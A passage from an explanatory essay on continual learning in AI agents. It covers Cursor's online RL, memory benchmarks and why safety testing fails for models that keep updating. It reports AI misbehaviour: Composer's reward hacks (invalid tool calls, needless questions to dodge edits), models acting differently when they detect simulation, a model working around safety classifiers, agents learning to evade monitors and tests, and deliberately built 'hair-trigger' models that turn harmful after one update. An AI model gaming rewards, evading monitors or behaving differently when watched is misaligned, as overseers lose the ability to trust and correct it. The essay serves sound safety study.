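2. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. If its answers have improved, the program trains the original model to write more self-edits of that kind.

The base model, with 7 billion weights, answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any training. Fine-tuning on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on study material that the model wrote raised it to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of practice at writing such material, the score was 47.0 per cent, slightly higher than with material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. So a model can learn a lot or almost nothing from the same passage, depending on how it is presented.

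SEAL can also choose its training settings. On visual puzzles, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to the right answer, compared with 20 per cent before it had practised choosing settings. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

To avoid relying on old data, Zweiger and colleagues also generated and scored new self-edits after each update. Whether a self-edit helps depends on what the model already knows, so a score from an earlier version may be wrong for the current one. Each test took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training and testing a separate copy of the model, and one round required 250 tests. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which a working agent rarely has. When the model learned a series of passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

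*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the system, including one that changes its scaffold. Existing self-edits are limited to training data and settings because the full range of possible changes is too large to search.

### Which problems does AI 2027 avoid?

OpenBrain's daily loop in *AI 2027* avoids many of these difficulties because it mostly uses exercises that come with scores, so nobody has to guess whether a user was satisfied. The loop also uses RL on fresh data from the model's own attempts, which should limit forgetting. A huge batch can include thousands of old tasks alongside the new ones, so that one update works for all of them. An agent with a single user has none of these advantages, since it might collect only a few dozen examples in a week, all from the same kind of work.

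The loop is less useful for long tasks. A week-long exercise produces its final score only after a week, and if the agent gets new weights every day, several versions of the agent may have worked on it. OpenBrain could score the steps along the way, but for real research that requires a judge who can recognise a promising step before anyone knows the result.

Loss of plasticity could also be a problem, especially because Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 may largely be stages in the training of one model. Larger batches don't prevent it, and the robot lost its ability to walk even though its task never changed. OpenBrain might keep the weights small, reset unused units or go back to an earlier checkpoint, but no published experiment has tested these remedies on a model of that size over months of RL. The problem could be hard to notice, because a model that is losing its ability to learn would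 look much like one that has run out of easy improvements. OpenBrain could check by training the current model and an older checkpoint on the same new exercises and seeing whether the older one learned faster.

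## How close have real systems come to continuous training?

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has publicly come closest to continuous training. It has updated the weights of two of its models several times a day, using data on how customers responded to the models' work.

### Tab: learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab is a small, fast model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which in 2025 meant more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor therefore gets a large amount of feedback without paying anyone to write it.

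Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor used this feedback, with a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

On average, a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. The model therefore does best by making suggestions only when the chance is above 25 per cent. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate small model to filter out weak suggestions, whereas Cursor trained Tab itself not to make them.

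The training method needs on-policy data, which comes from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Deployment is therefore a step in training, instead of following it as it usually does.

The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. If they had previously accepted 30 out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. This helps someone trying to concentrate, but most of the improvement seems to come from making fewer bad suggestions, not more good ones.

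### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is a much larger model that works as a coding agent. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for it:

1. *Serve.* Customers work with the current checkpoint.
2. *Collect.* Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these sessions.
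3. *Score.* Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
4. *Update.* The training program calculates a change to all the weights.
5. *Test.* Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
6. *Deploy.* If the results are good, customers get the new version.

One round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions in a day. Each update needs a large batch because the feedback is noisy. For example, a user might delete a good edit after changing their mind about the feature.

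Cursor also trains Composer on simulated coding tasks. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer, who gives vague instructions and interrupts, is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions avoids this problem.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among users of Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. If these are relative changes, and 80 out of 100 edits stayed before, about 82 would now. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users were in the test or how many updates the gains took, so it's hard to tell whether the gains would keep adding up over months.

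### Two reward hacks

Composer also learned ways to avoid low scores without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

Broken calls can become more common even if the training program never rewards them. When an attempt at a hard task fails, training makes that kind of attempt less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to one, so something else becomes more likely, and broken calls were the one kind of failure that training never discouraged. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and scoring them as failures. Cursor doesn't explain in its post how anyone noticed the problem.

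The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when the instructions are unclear, but the reward didn't limit questions to those cases, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Employees noticed this while monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the rate stabilised.

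### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their code to work and will object if it doesn't, which alerts developers to each attempted hack much as a bug report would.

Federico Cassano, another Cursor researcher, who led the research on Composer 2, describes this kind of cheating in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment. It then tries tricks that earn a higher reward there, and it behaves differently in production. Training on real sessions removes this particular gap.

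The claim about real users depends on an assumption Cursor states openly, that the reward captures what users want. In both of its examples, the reward didn't. A user who got a needless question may well have been annoyed, but that annoyance did not correct the model, and an employee had to notice a falling line on a chart. If the hack had not affected a number Cursor was already tracking, it might have lasted much longer.

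Users also can't object to a fault they don't see. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other people's passwords. The user tries the page and keeps the edit. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour, but people might not notice the flaw until a year later, so training would make that kind of code more likely. Composer could also reduce dissatisfied replies by confidently and falsely stating that all the tests have passed.

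This gets worse as the agent improves. An experienced programmer can check a ten-line edit, but people will increasingly give agents work that they couldn't do themselves or don't have time to read. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. That should help when the result is easy to judge, such as whether a button works, but it won't help much with a security review, which customers pay for because they can't make the judgement themselves.

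### How similar is this to Agent-2?

Cursor's models got new weights more often than Agent-2 does in *AI 2027*, and they learned more from real work. In other ways they were much more limited:

| | Tab | Composer | Agent-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between versions | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours | A day |
| Main source of daily data | Suggestions to users | Users' coding sessions | Exercises, attempted by the previous version |
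| Length of task | One suggestion | Usually under an hour before feedback | Up to long research tasks |
| Range of work | Code completion | Software engineering in Cursor | Coding, games and AI research |
| Who judges the work | Users | Users | Automatic checks and other models |
| Who can see changes in behaviour | Cursor and its customers | Cursor and its customers | OpenBrain |

Like OpenBrain, Cursor retrains its model repeatedly, so a programmer who corrects Composer today has only a tiny influence on tomorrow's version. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work. These could learn a company's coding habits, but probably still not the preferences of one person who makes a few corrections a week.

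Composer 2's main training run was closer to OpenBrain's daily loop, although Cursor did most of that training before release and on simulated tasks. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, trained it further on text, and then applied large-scale RL. According to Sequoia Capital's interview, copies of the model in four widely separated computing clusters attempted tasks while another part of the system updated the weights. A new set of weights was ready every 5 to 15 minutes.

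The full set of weights takes up about a terabyte, which would be slow to send around the world that often. Each step changes only some of the weights, so Cursor and its partner Fireworks sent just the differences, which made the transfer about 20 times smaller. The copies didn't wait for one another, so some attempts came from slightly outdated weights. Cursor accepted this because its chips would otherwise have been idle about half the time.

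A loop in which a model generates data, trains on it and generates better data is an ordinary part of RL. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also uses the model for work during the training run and never ends the run. The engineering for frequent updates exists, at least at Cursor's scale, but Cursor hasn't shown that a general agent can keep improving through months of them.

Cursor still relies on named releases. It says Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 on the same Kimi base, is a substantial improvement over Composer 2, and credits more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. The gains of a few per cent that it reported from real-time RL look more like minor refinements.

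### Do agents with frozen weights improve with experience?

Most agents keep the same weights and rely on text from earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that text helps by giving agents series of related problems in six areas, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each series has a hidden pattern that an agent could discover along the way but couldn't have learned in training.

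In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should soon need very few. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so the agent also has to notice that part of what it learned is now wrong.

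A strong model could score well here without learning anything. The researchers therefore also ran each agent on the same problems with its memory wiped every time, and calculated

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If an agent scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25 per cent. It has achieved a quarter of the improvement that was possible. The results for two of the models were:

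| How the agent keeps its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stays in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent that shortens long conversations (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories automatically | not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | not tested | 8.6% |

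The simplest method, keeping everything in the context window, got the best result, 25.4 per cent. Asawa and colleagues conclude that it works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad and ACE, which also cost the most to run, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4. The margins of error are also wide, at 9 percentage points either way for GPT-5.4 with full context.

More capable models weren't always better learners. Gemini 3 Flash, Google's smaller and cheaper model, had a gain of 16.4 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is some evidence against Greenblatt's suggestion that general progress might produce on-the-job learning, though one pair of models is a small sample.

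The best system learned clearly in some series and hardly at all in others. It did well at tracking which radio channels were in use over 90 scans, which mainly requires remembering transmitters that have gone quiet. It gained almost nothing in poker, the software project or a set of medical studies. Experts had confirmed that the medical studies contained a pattern to find, but the agents seemed to follow misleading correlations. Agents also held on to early mistakes about the database after feedback had exposed those mistakes.

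Remembering past tasks can even make an agent worse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task series in coding, research and language reasoning. In the controlled series, later tasks deliberately reuse solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones, while the tasks in the other series weren't chosen to have anything in common. The controlled series showed clear differences in how well agents with different memory designs picked up new lessons. In the other series, and on tasks held back for testing, the gains from memory were often small and sometimes negative. The paper's own design, MemProbe, stores records of past work, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out unreliable experiences before saving them.

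A real job probably falls between the two. An accountant's invoices resemble one another, but this month's unusual invoice may look like last month's and need the opposite treatment. *AGENTCL* suggests that deciding when an old lesson applies is at least as hard as storing it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) comes closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, the first assignment is to work out which bug fixes a chip design needs, and the fifth is to write a notice for customers about chips already on sale. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. When agents got feedback on a failed attempt and a second try, they typically improved by 5.3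 percentage points.

These scores reflect learning less than the test's name suggests. An agent passes an assignment only if it meets every one of about 27 criteria. An agent that met each criterion 97 per cent of the time, independently, would pass just 44 per cent of assignments, however well it remembered the previous ones. The overall score therefore mixes ability with learning, a problem that the gain measure in *Continual Learning Bench* avoids.

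Newer models may also make better use of their notes. monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5*, a post on Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, reports that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. *Continual Learning Bench* tested models from before Fable 5, so its scores are probably out of date. It also left out methods that change the weights, so it can't show whether Cursor's approach would do better. Its series contain only tens of problems, so they are much shorter than Patel's six months.

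### What the largest companies do

None of the leading companies has said that it updates a public model's weights every day. Instead, they release new named models. The research group Epoch AI lists six record-setting models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and April 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, at intervals of four to nine weeks. That is faster than the three-monthly schedule that would have slowed OpenBrain down, although some of these models were specialised versions rather than simple replacements.

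Anthropic's policy is not to change the weights behind a model identifier between releases. In early 2026, the publication Transformer wrote that deployed frontier models generally have frozen weights. Customers can sometimes add weights of their own. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets a business train a small set of extra weights for Gemini, but the business has to start this separate round of training itself.

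xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may be an exception. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, on the blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories, describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week based on real use. In March 2026, Musk posted that Grok was getting faster and smarter every week, according to BASENOR's *Grok Is Getting Faster and Smarter Every Week, Musk Says* (2026). Neither statement establishes that Grok's weights changed weekly. A company can make a chatbot faster or more useful by changing its instructions, its search tool or the software that runs it. If xAI did retrain on users' conversations each week, it would be doing roughly what Cursor does, but for a far wider range of requests.

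The learning that most companies offer is memory. Claude's memory of past chats is a database separate from the model's weights, and the model reads it much as it would an attached file. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's work agents, Claude Cowork and Codex, in similar terms. Their developers set fixed procedures for saving memories and skills, but the agents have some choice within them over what to keep and reuse.

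Anthropic and Microsoft also offer memory features for agents that businesses build. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) points out that when an agent writes down a lesson after a task, the record of what happened can't establish that the lesson is correct, applies elsewhere or is still true. For example, an agent might conclude from one failed login that a system is closed on Fridays. The paper's remedy is to let the agent go back and check the lesson.

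OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made memory central to the company's plans. In The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025), he looked forward to an AI with "infinite, perfect memory" that could recall every detail of a person's life, and said OpenAI was working towards this in 2026. Perfect recall would solve the problem of lost sessions, but it wouldn't necessarily help an agent draw the right lesson from what it recalled, which the agents in *Continual Learning Bench* often failed to do.

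### What Anthropic's leaders expect

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December 2026, no company had announced that it had done so.

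In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that continual learning might not be necessary. He thought that broad training combined with in-context learning could be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", or at least for a large part of it. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and he regarded longer context windows as an engineering problem, not a research problem. He said Anthropic was also working on a single model that learns on the job, and that this had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

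Amodei's main evidence was coding. Engineers at Anthropic rarely complained that Claude hadn't worked at the company for a year, because it could read the code and pick up in minutes what a new employee might need six months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of its knowledge is written down. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since it means reading can replace experience when the right material exists.

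They were both right about this, I think, in the sense that the disagreement is about how much of other jobs is written down.

For the video editor, Amodei imagined an AI that would study Patel's old interviews, edit history and audience comments, and question his staff before starting. He guessed that there was a roughly even chance this was one to three years away.

Patel had rated his own tools five out of ten in June 2025, and in this interview he gave them perhaps seven for picking out clips. They had improved because companies released better models, but he still had no way to help them get better at his particular job.

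### What companies don't disclose

Outsiders know much less about the models that companies use internally. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. This confirms that employees were using the model, but it doesn't show whether the model was still being trained, because the name could refer to one checkpoint or a series of them.

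Companies have not published how often their internal agents get new weights, or how much of their employees' work with those agents goes into training. Some indirect signs suggest that they still think in terms of separate models. In November 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a rule that would be hard to apply to a model that changed every day.

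That is weak evidence about the whole industry. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain begins updating Agent-2 daily in January 2027 but uses it only internally. A real company that did the same could keep selling an older model with fixed weights, and its customers would see no difference.

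## What does a test tell you about a model that keeps changing?

Test results apply to the checkpoint that the testers had. An agent that keeps learning soon differs from that checkpoint, so a company can test it thoroughly and still know little about the version people are using.

### The argument behind a safety test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of 1,000 simulated sessions, and its developer considers this low enough for release. The decision relies on a short argument:

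1. This checkpoint misbehaved in 3 per cent of the test sessions.
2. The test sessions resemble real ones.
3. Users will get this checkpoint.
4. Therefore about 3 per cent of real sessions will involve misbehaviour.

The second step is shaky for any model, since a simulation may leave out whatever makes real sessions go wrong. The third step has usually been safe. In the process the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes, a government institute receives a model from the developer, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases the same model. Laws that require tests before release also depend on the released model being the one that was tested.

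With daily updates, the third step is false from the second day. The developer must now also assume that the updates since the test haven't changed the model's behaviour much. Ordinary use might make that assumption false. The Initiative's imaginary CodeBot refuses to help with hacking, and some users object that they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies its users, it will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to relax its rules.

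Keeping the weights fixed doesn't fully protect the argument. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe an agent's behaviour as

p(output | z, x)

The probability of each possible output depends on the input x and the agent's internal state z, which includes the weights, any stored memories and the conversation so far. In a frozen system without memory, every user starts each conversation with the same z. If an agent keeps notes, z differs between users and changes as each user works with it. Testing that agent with an empty memory shows only how it behaves before it has taken any notes.

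*SEABench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that change in this way while their weights stay the same. It separates the tasks in which an agent may save something from the later tasks that evaluate it, which may be of a different kind. For example, a skill that an agent saves while solving a maths problem might affect how it later sets up a calendar invitation. Testers could fill an agent's memory with invented entries, but several months of convincing entries would be hard to write because real ones follow from one another.

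It is also hard to guess which behaviour to test after an update. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it bring up goblins more often, which probably nobody had a test for.

### The last-mover advantage

Developers now do much of their safety work near the end of a model's development. They train the model to predict text and carry out tasks, then train it to refuse dangerous requests, and then test it. The safety training may remove a bad habit learned earlier, and the tests may catch the habit if it remains. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety measures. Safety measures lose this advantage when an agent keeps learning after its release, because later learning can undo the safety training after the tests are over.

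Continual learning also weakens two other safety measures. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, from a model's pretraining data, but a continual learner could come across the material while working and remember it. A company that offers fine-tuning today can scan a customer's whole dataset before training on it, but a malicious customer could give a continual learner the same material in small pieces that each look harmless.

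Continual learning can also complicate monitoring. A developer might use a weaker but more trustworthy model to check a stronger agent's actions. If the agent learns from which actions the checker rejects, it is in effect training to get past the checker. A partial solution is to throw out any update that comes from a rejected action.

The company could also end every update with some safety training, so that it again comes last. Standard methods aren't designed for this. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that they assume a single round of training on a fixed set of human preferences, so a later correction means repeating the whole process. It suggests penalising each update for moving away from behaviour the developer has already approved, much as elastic weight consolidation protects old skills. This might work for a daily update to the weights, but it wouldn't cover what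 an agent writes in its notes between updates.

### When the results arrive too late

Suppose a full set of safety tests takes 14 days. With daily updates, the current model is 14 versions ahead of the tested one when the results arrive. With a new version every five hours, as at Cursor, it is about 67 versions ahead (14 × 24 / 5). Cursor's own tests are short enough to fit into each five-hour round.

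A company could instead hold back every version until its own 14 days of testing are over. If it started testing a new version every day, it would have 14 sets of tests running at once, and each day it could switch to the version that had just finished. The third step of the argument would be true again, but the company would always be using a model two weeks older than its newest. In June of *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress is ten times faster than normal, so a two-week delay would set OpenBrain back by about 20 weeks of ordinary progress.

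OpenBrain could manage the delay better than Cursor. Untested versions could do the practice exercises on isolated machines while tested ones did the real research. Cursor has to release a version to learn from it, so after a two-week wait, customers' feedback would apply to a model 67 versions behind the one in training.

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", so it would have no clear starting point if training never ended. Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and objects that two weeks is far too short.

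### When each change is too small to notice

Faster tests would not be enough either. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 3 per cent of sessions at first, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. The company tests every version on 1,000 scenarios. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.54 percentage points

A comparison between two versions includes the chance error of both, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.54, or about 0.8 points, which is eight times the real daily change. If the company investigated whenever a version looked at least two standard errors worse than the previous day's, it would investigate on about 3 per cent of days, compared with about 2 per cent if the agent weren't changing at all. The company would need about 235,000 scenarios a day for a daily rise of 0.1 points to equal two standard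 errors.

After 30 days, the agent misbehaves in 6 per cent of sessions, up from 3 per cent at the original checkpoint. The standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so the rise is more than three standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. The company could detect the problem with the tests it already runs, provided it keeps the original results and compares every new version with them. If it compared each version only with the previous one, it could approve all 30 updates and end up with an agent that misbehaves twice as often as the original.

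In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in software that plans the movements of self-driving cars. When they updated a planner on one type of driving situation at a time, its driving score fell below that of the originally deployed version and stayed there. But a common measure of forgetting, which compares the final version with the one that had just learned each situation, showed no detectable change.

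More careful statistics would help. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes much of the error from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining this method with averaging several answers to each question can detect differences several times smaller. If the standard error in the example fell from 0.8 to 0.2 points, the daily change would still be half a standard error, but the company would probably notice the rise within a week.

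On the other hand, the true standard errors may be larger than reported. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate their standard errors by 40 to 60 per cent. In the worst case, the 3-point rise would be little more than one standard error. The paper's method includes testing the same model twice to measure how much the results differ when the model hasn't changed.

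### A model that a single update can break

An agent's behaviour could also change suddenly. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could pass every test and then become dangerous after a single harmless-looking update. They presented their paper, *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

They start with a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question and an answer the model must not give to it. They call a model aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair, and robustly aligned if this is still true after one training step of any size on a given set of data. They prove that an aligned model isn't necessarily robustly aligned. They also prove that no black-box test, meaning one based only on a model's answers, can establish that a model is robustly aligned, even if the testers can ask every possible question.

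This is because two models can give exactly the same answers with different weights, and the same training can then change them differently. Consider a tiny model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Model A has the weights 1 and 1, and model B has 10 and 0.1. Both return any input unchanged, so no question can tell them apart. Now train each of them for one step on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the right answer is 2. With a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, the results are:

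| | Weights before | Answer before | Weights after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Model B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01 |

The slope of the loss for each weight depends on the size of the other weight, so B's small weight changes a lot. A larger network has enough freedom of this kind that someone could choose its weights so that a particular update produces a particular forbidden answer.

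The proof covers an update to the last two layers of a network and uses the squared error, though Bakman and colleagues think it extends to other losses. It also requires, fairly mildly, that the update have some error to correct and that its data have some mathematical connection to the forbidden question. A more important limitation is that whoever builds the model has to choose its weights with the update data and step size in mind. For every update, there is some model that passes all the tests and then fails after that update. This doesn't mean that one model would fail after every update, or that such models are common.

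Bakman and colleagues then built language models with this flaw, starting from Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion). They trained each model to behave well with its current weights but badly with the weights it would have after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They did this for three kinds of bad behaviour: obeying harmful requests, answering trivia questions dishonestly, and revealing private facts (about invented authors) that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

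The flawed Llama models gave these results:

| Data used for the single update | Safe replies to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Score on private facts (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| The same 32 Alpaca instructions | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Other Alpaca instructions | 9.4% | 8.1% | 1 |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
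| GSM8K, a set of maths problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

An ordinary Llama model hardly changed after any of these updates. The flaw mostly carried over to similar data but not to maths problems. It also depended on the size of the step. When Bakman and colleagues tried to build models that would start misbehaving after a step one-tenth as large, the models either misbehaved from the start or didn't get worse after it.

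### Would ordinary training do this?

Somebody would probably have to build such a model deliberately. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that normal training commonly produces them. A supplier of open weights could build one, since other companies often train those models further. So could an AI that designs its own successor, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

Ordinary updates can still weaken a model's safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on the Alpaca or Dolly datasets can do this by accident, and that as few as ten deliberately harmful examples can compromise a model's safety. The comparison models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* may show a mild form of the same effect. On one set of 500 harmful requests, the unmodified Mistral model's share of safe replies fell from 85.2 to 78.8 per cent after a single step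 on Dolly, a drop of about two and a half standard errors. The share fell by about as much after a step on maths problems and by 4.3 points after one on the original Alpaca data, but barely changed after a step on other Alpaca data.

A sudden collapse is also much easier to detect than a slow decline. If a model's share of safe replies fell from 95 to 9 per cent, 20 questions would be enough to reveal the drop. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against testing a model only before an update, but a weaker one against frequent updates, as long as the company tests each new version before anyone uses it.

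Testers could also try some typical updates on a copy of the model before its release. Training the copy on Alpaca would have exposed the flawed Llama models, but training it on maths problems would not. A builder who knew the tests could train the model to pass them, as Bakman and colleagues point out, so keeping some of the tests secret would help.

Another approach is to examine the weights, which differ between model A and model B even though no question can distinguish the two. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that researchers will be able to identify the parts of a network that make it refuse harmful requests, perhaps 50 features, and check after every update that they are still there. This could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But existing methods mostly describe a network at one moment, and no mature method tracks such features as the network learns.

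### Testing where an agent might go

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating an agent's whole trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it gains experience. Before release, testers would put many copies of the agent in a simulated workplace and let them learn for months of simulated time. They would regularly pause the learning and run ordinary tests. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the agent could develop, and how often.

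The developer could use the same results to train a second model to forecast how an agent will change, given its current state and the work it is about to do. After release, these forecasts could help the developer decide when to pause an agent's learning or undo some of it.

Agent-2 would be relatively easy to follow, because all its copies get the same weights, so there is only one series of versions to test. Agents that learn on the job are harder to follow, because each one has its own history. Suppose a company ran 200 copies through six simulated months and tested each one every month with 4,100 sessions, about as many as Anthropic ran for Claude Sonnet 5.5. That would take 4.9 million sessions, on top of the simulated work. If none of the copies went wrong, the company could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of agents would go wrong under the same conditions, which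 could still mean up to 15,000 agents if a million users had one agent each.

Real users may also treat their agents in ways that no simulation includes. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two reasons why this could matter a great deal. An agent's development might be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences in its early experience lead to very different behaviour later. It might also have several stable patterns of behaviour. All 200 copies could settle into a harmless one, while an unusual series of requests would have led to a dangerous one. Good results from any number of copies can't rule out a dangerous pattern, although one bad case would prove that it exists.

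Nobody knows how common either problem is in real agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring this in existing agents that keep notes, and choosing learning methods that make behaviour easier to predict. For example, a developer could limit how much an agent may learn before its next check.

### Cheap tests, run often

In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, first given in 2025, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that current safety evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually. She imagines every Fortune 500 company updating its own model every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Testing every version would cost $720,000 a day even if each test cost only a dollar.

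Chan therefore wants tests that take so little time and compute that they can be run very often. One option is a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity as the model runs. Probes can detect problems about as well as a separate language model can, with a fraction of the compute.

Testers can also check whether a model is consistent. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, so testers can give it the same situation in both conditions and compare what it does. They don't need to know the right answer, which is useful when the law may have changed since they wrote the test. But a car that broke the law equally by day and by night would pass, so this can't be the only test.

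Cheap tests are less precise, but a company can combine the results of many. In the earlier example, if the company ran 100 scenarios a day instead of 1,000, the standard error of the difference between two days would be about 2.4 points, so a daily comparison could detect only big jumps. But if the company fits a straight line through 30 days of these results, the rise of 0.1 points a day is about 2.3 times its standard error. With 1,000 scenarios a day, the rise is about 7 times its standard error. The company could run short tests on every version, track the trend, and run the expensive tests only once a month or when the trend looked bad.

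*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of RL systems that keep learning after deployment, also calls for continual testing. The main danger is that an agent may learn to pass the tests. This is most likely if the test sessions or their results get into its training data, but it can also happen indirectly if the company keeps only updates that score well. Chan lists designing tests that don't encourage this as an open problem. A company could at least switch off learning during tests and regularly replace the questions, but new questions would make it harder to compare later results with the original ones.

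### Frozen releases, limits and readable notes

A company could let an agent keep learning internally and release a frozen copy every few months, after a full set of tests. Customers would get a tested version, although it would be somewhat out of date. This wouldn't protect the company itself, which would be using the newest and least tested version for its most important work. *AI 2027* places the danger in this internal use. The tests also wouldn't cover what the released copies later saved in their memories.

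With bounded updates, an agent could do some learning between tests without moving arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a maximum distance and automatically retesting any agent that exceeds it. The limit has to apply to the total distance from the tested checkpoint, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

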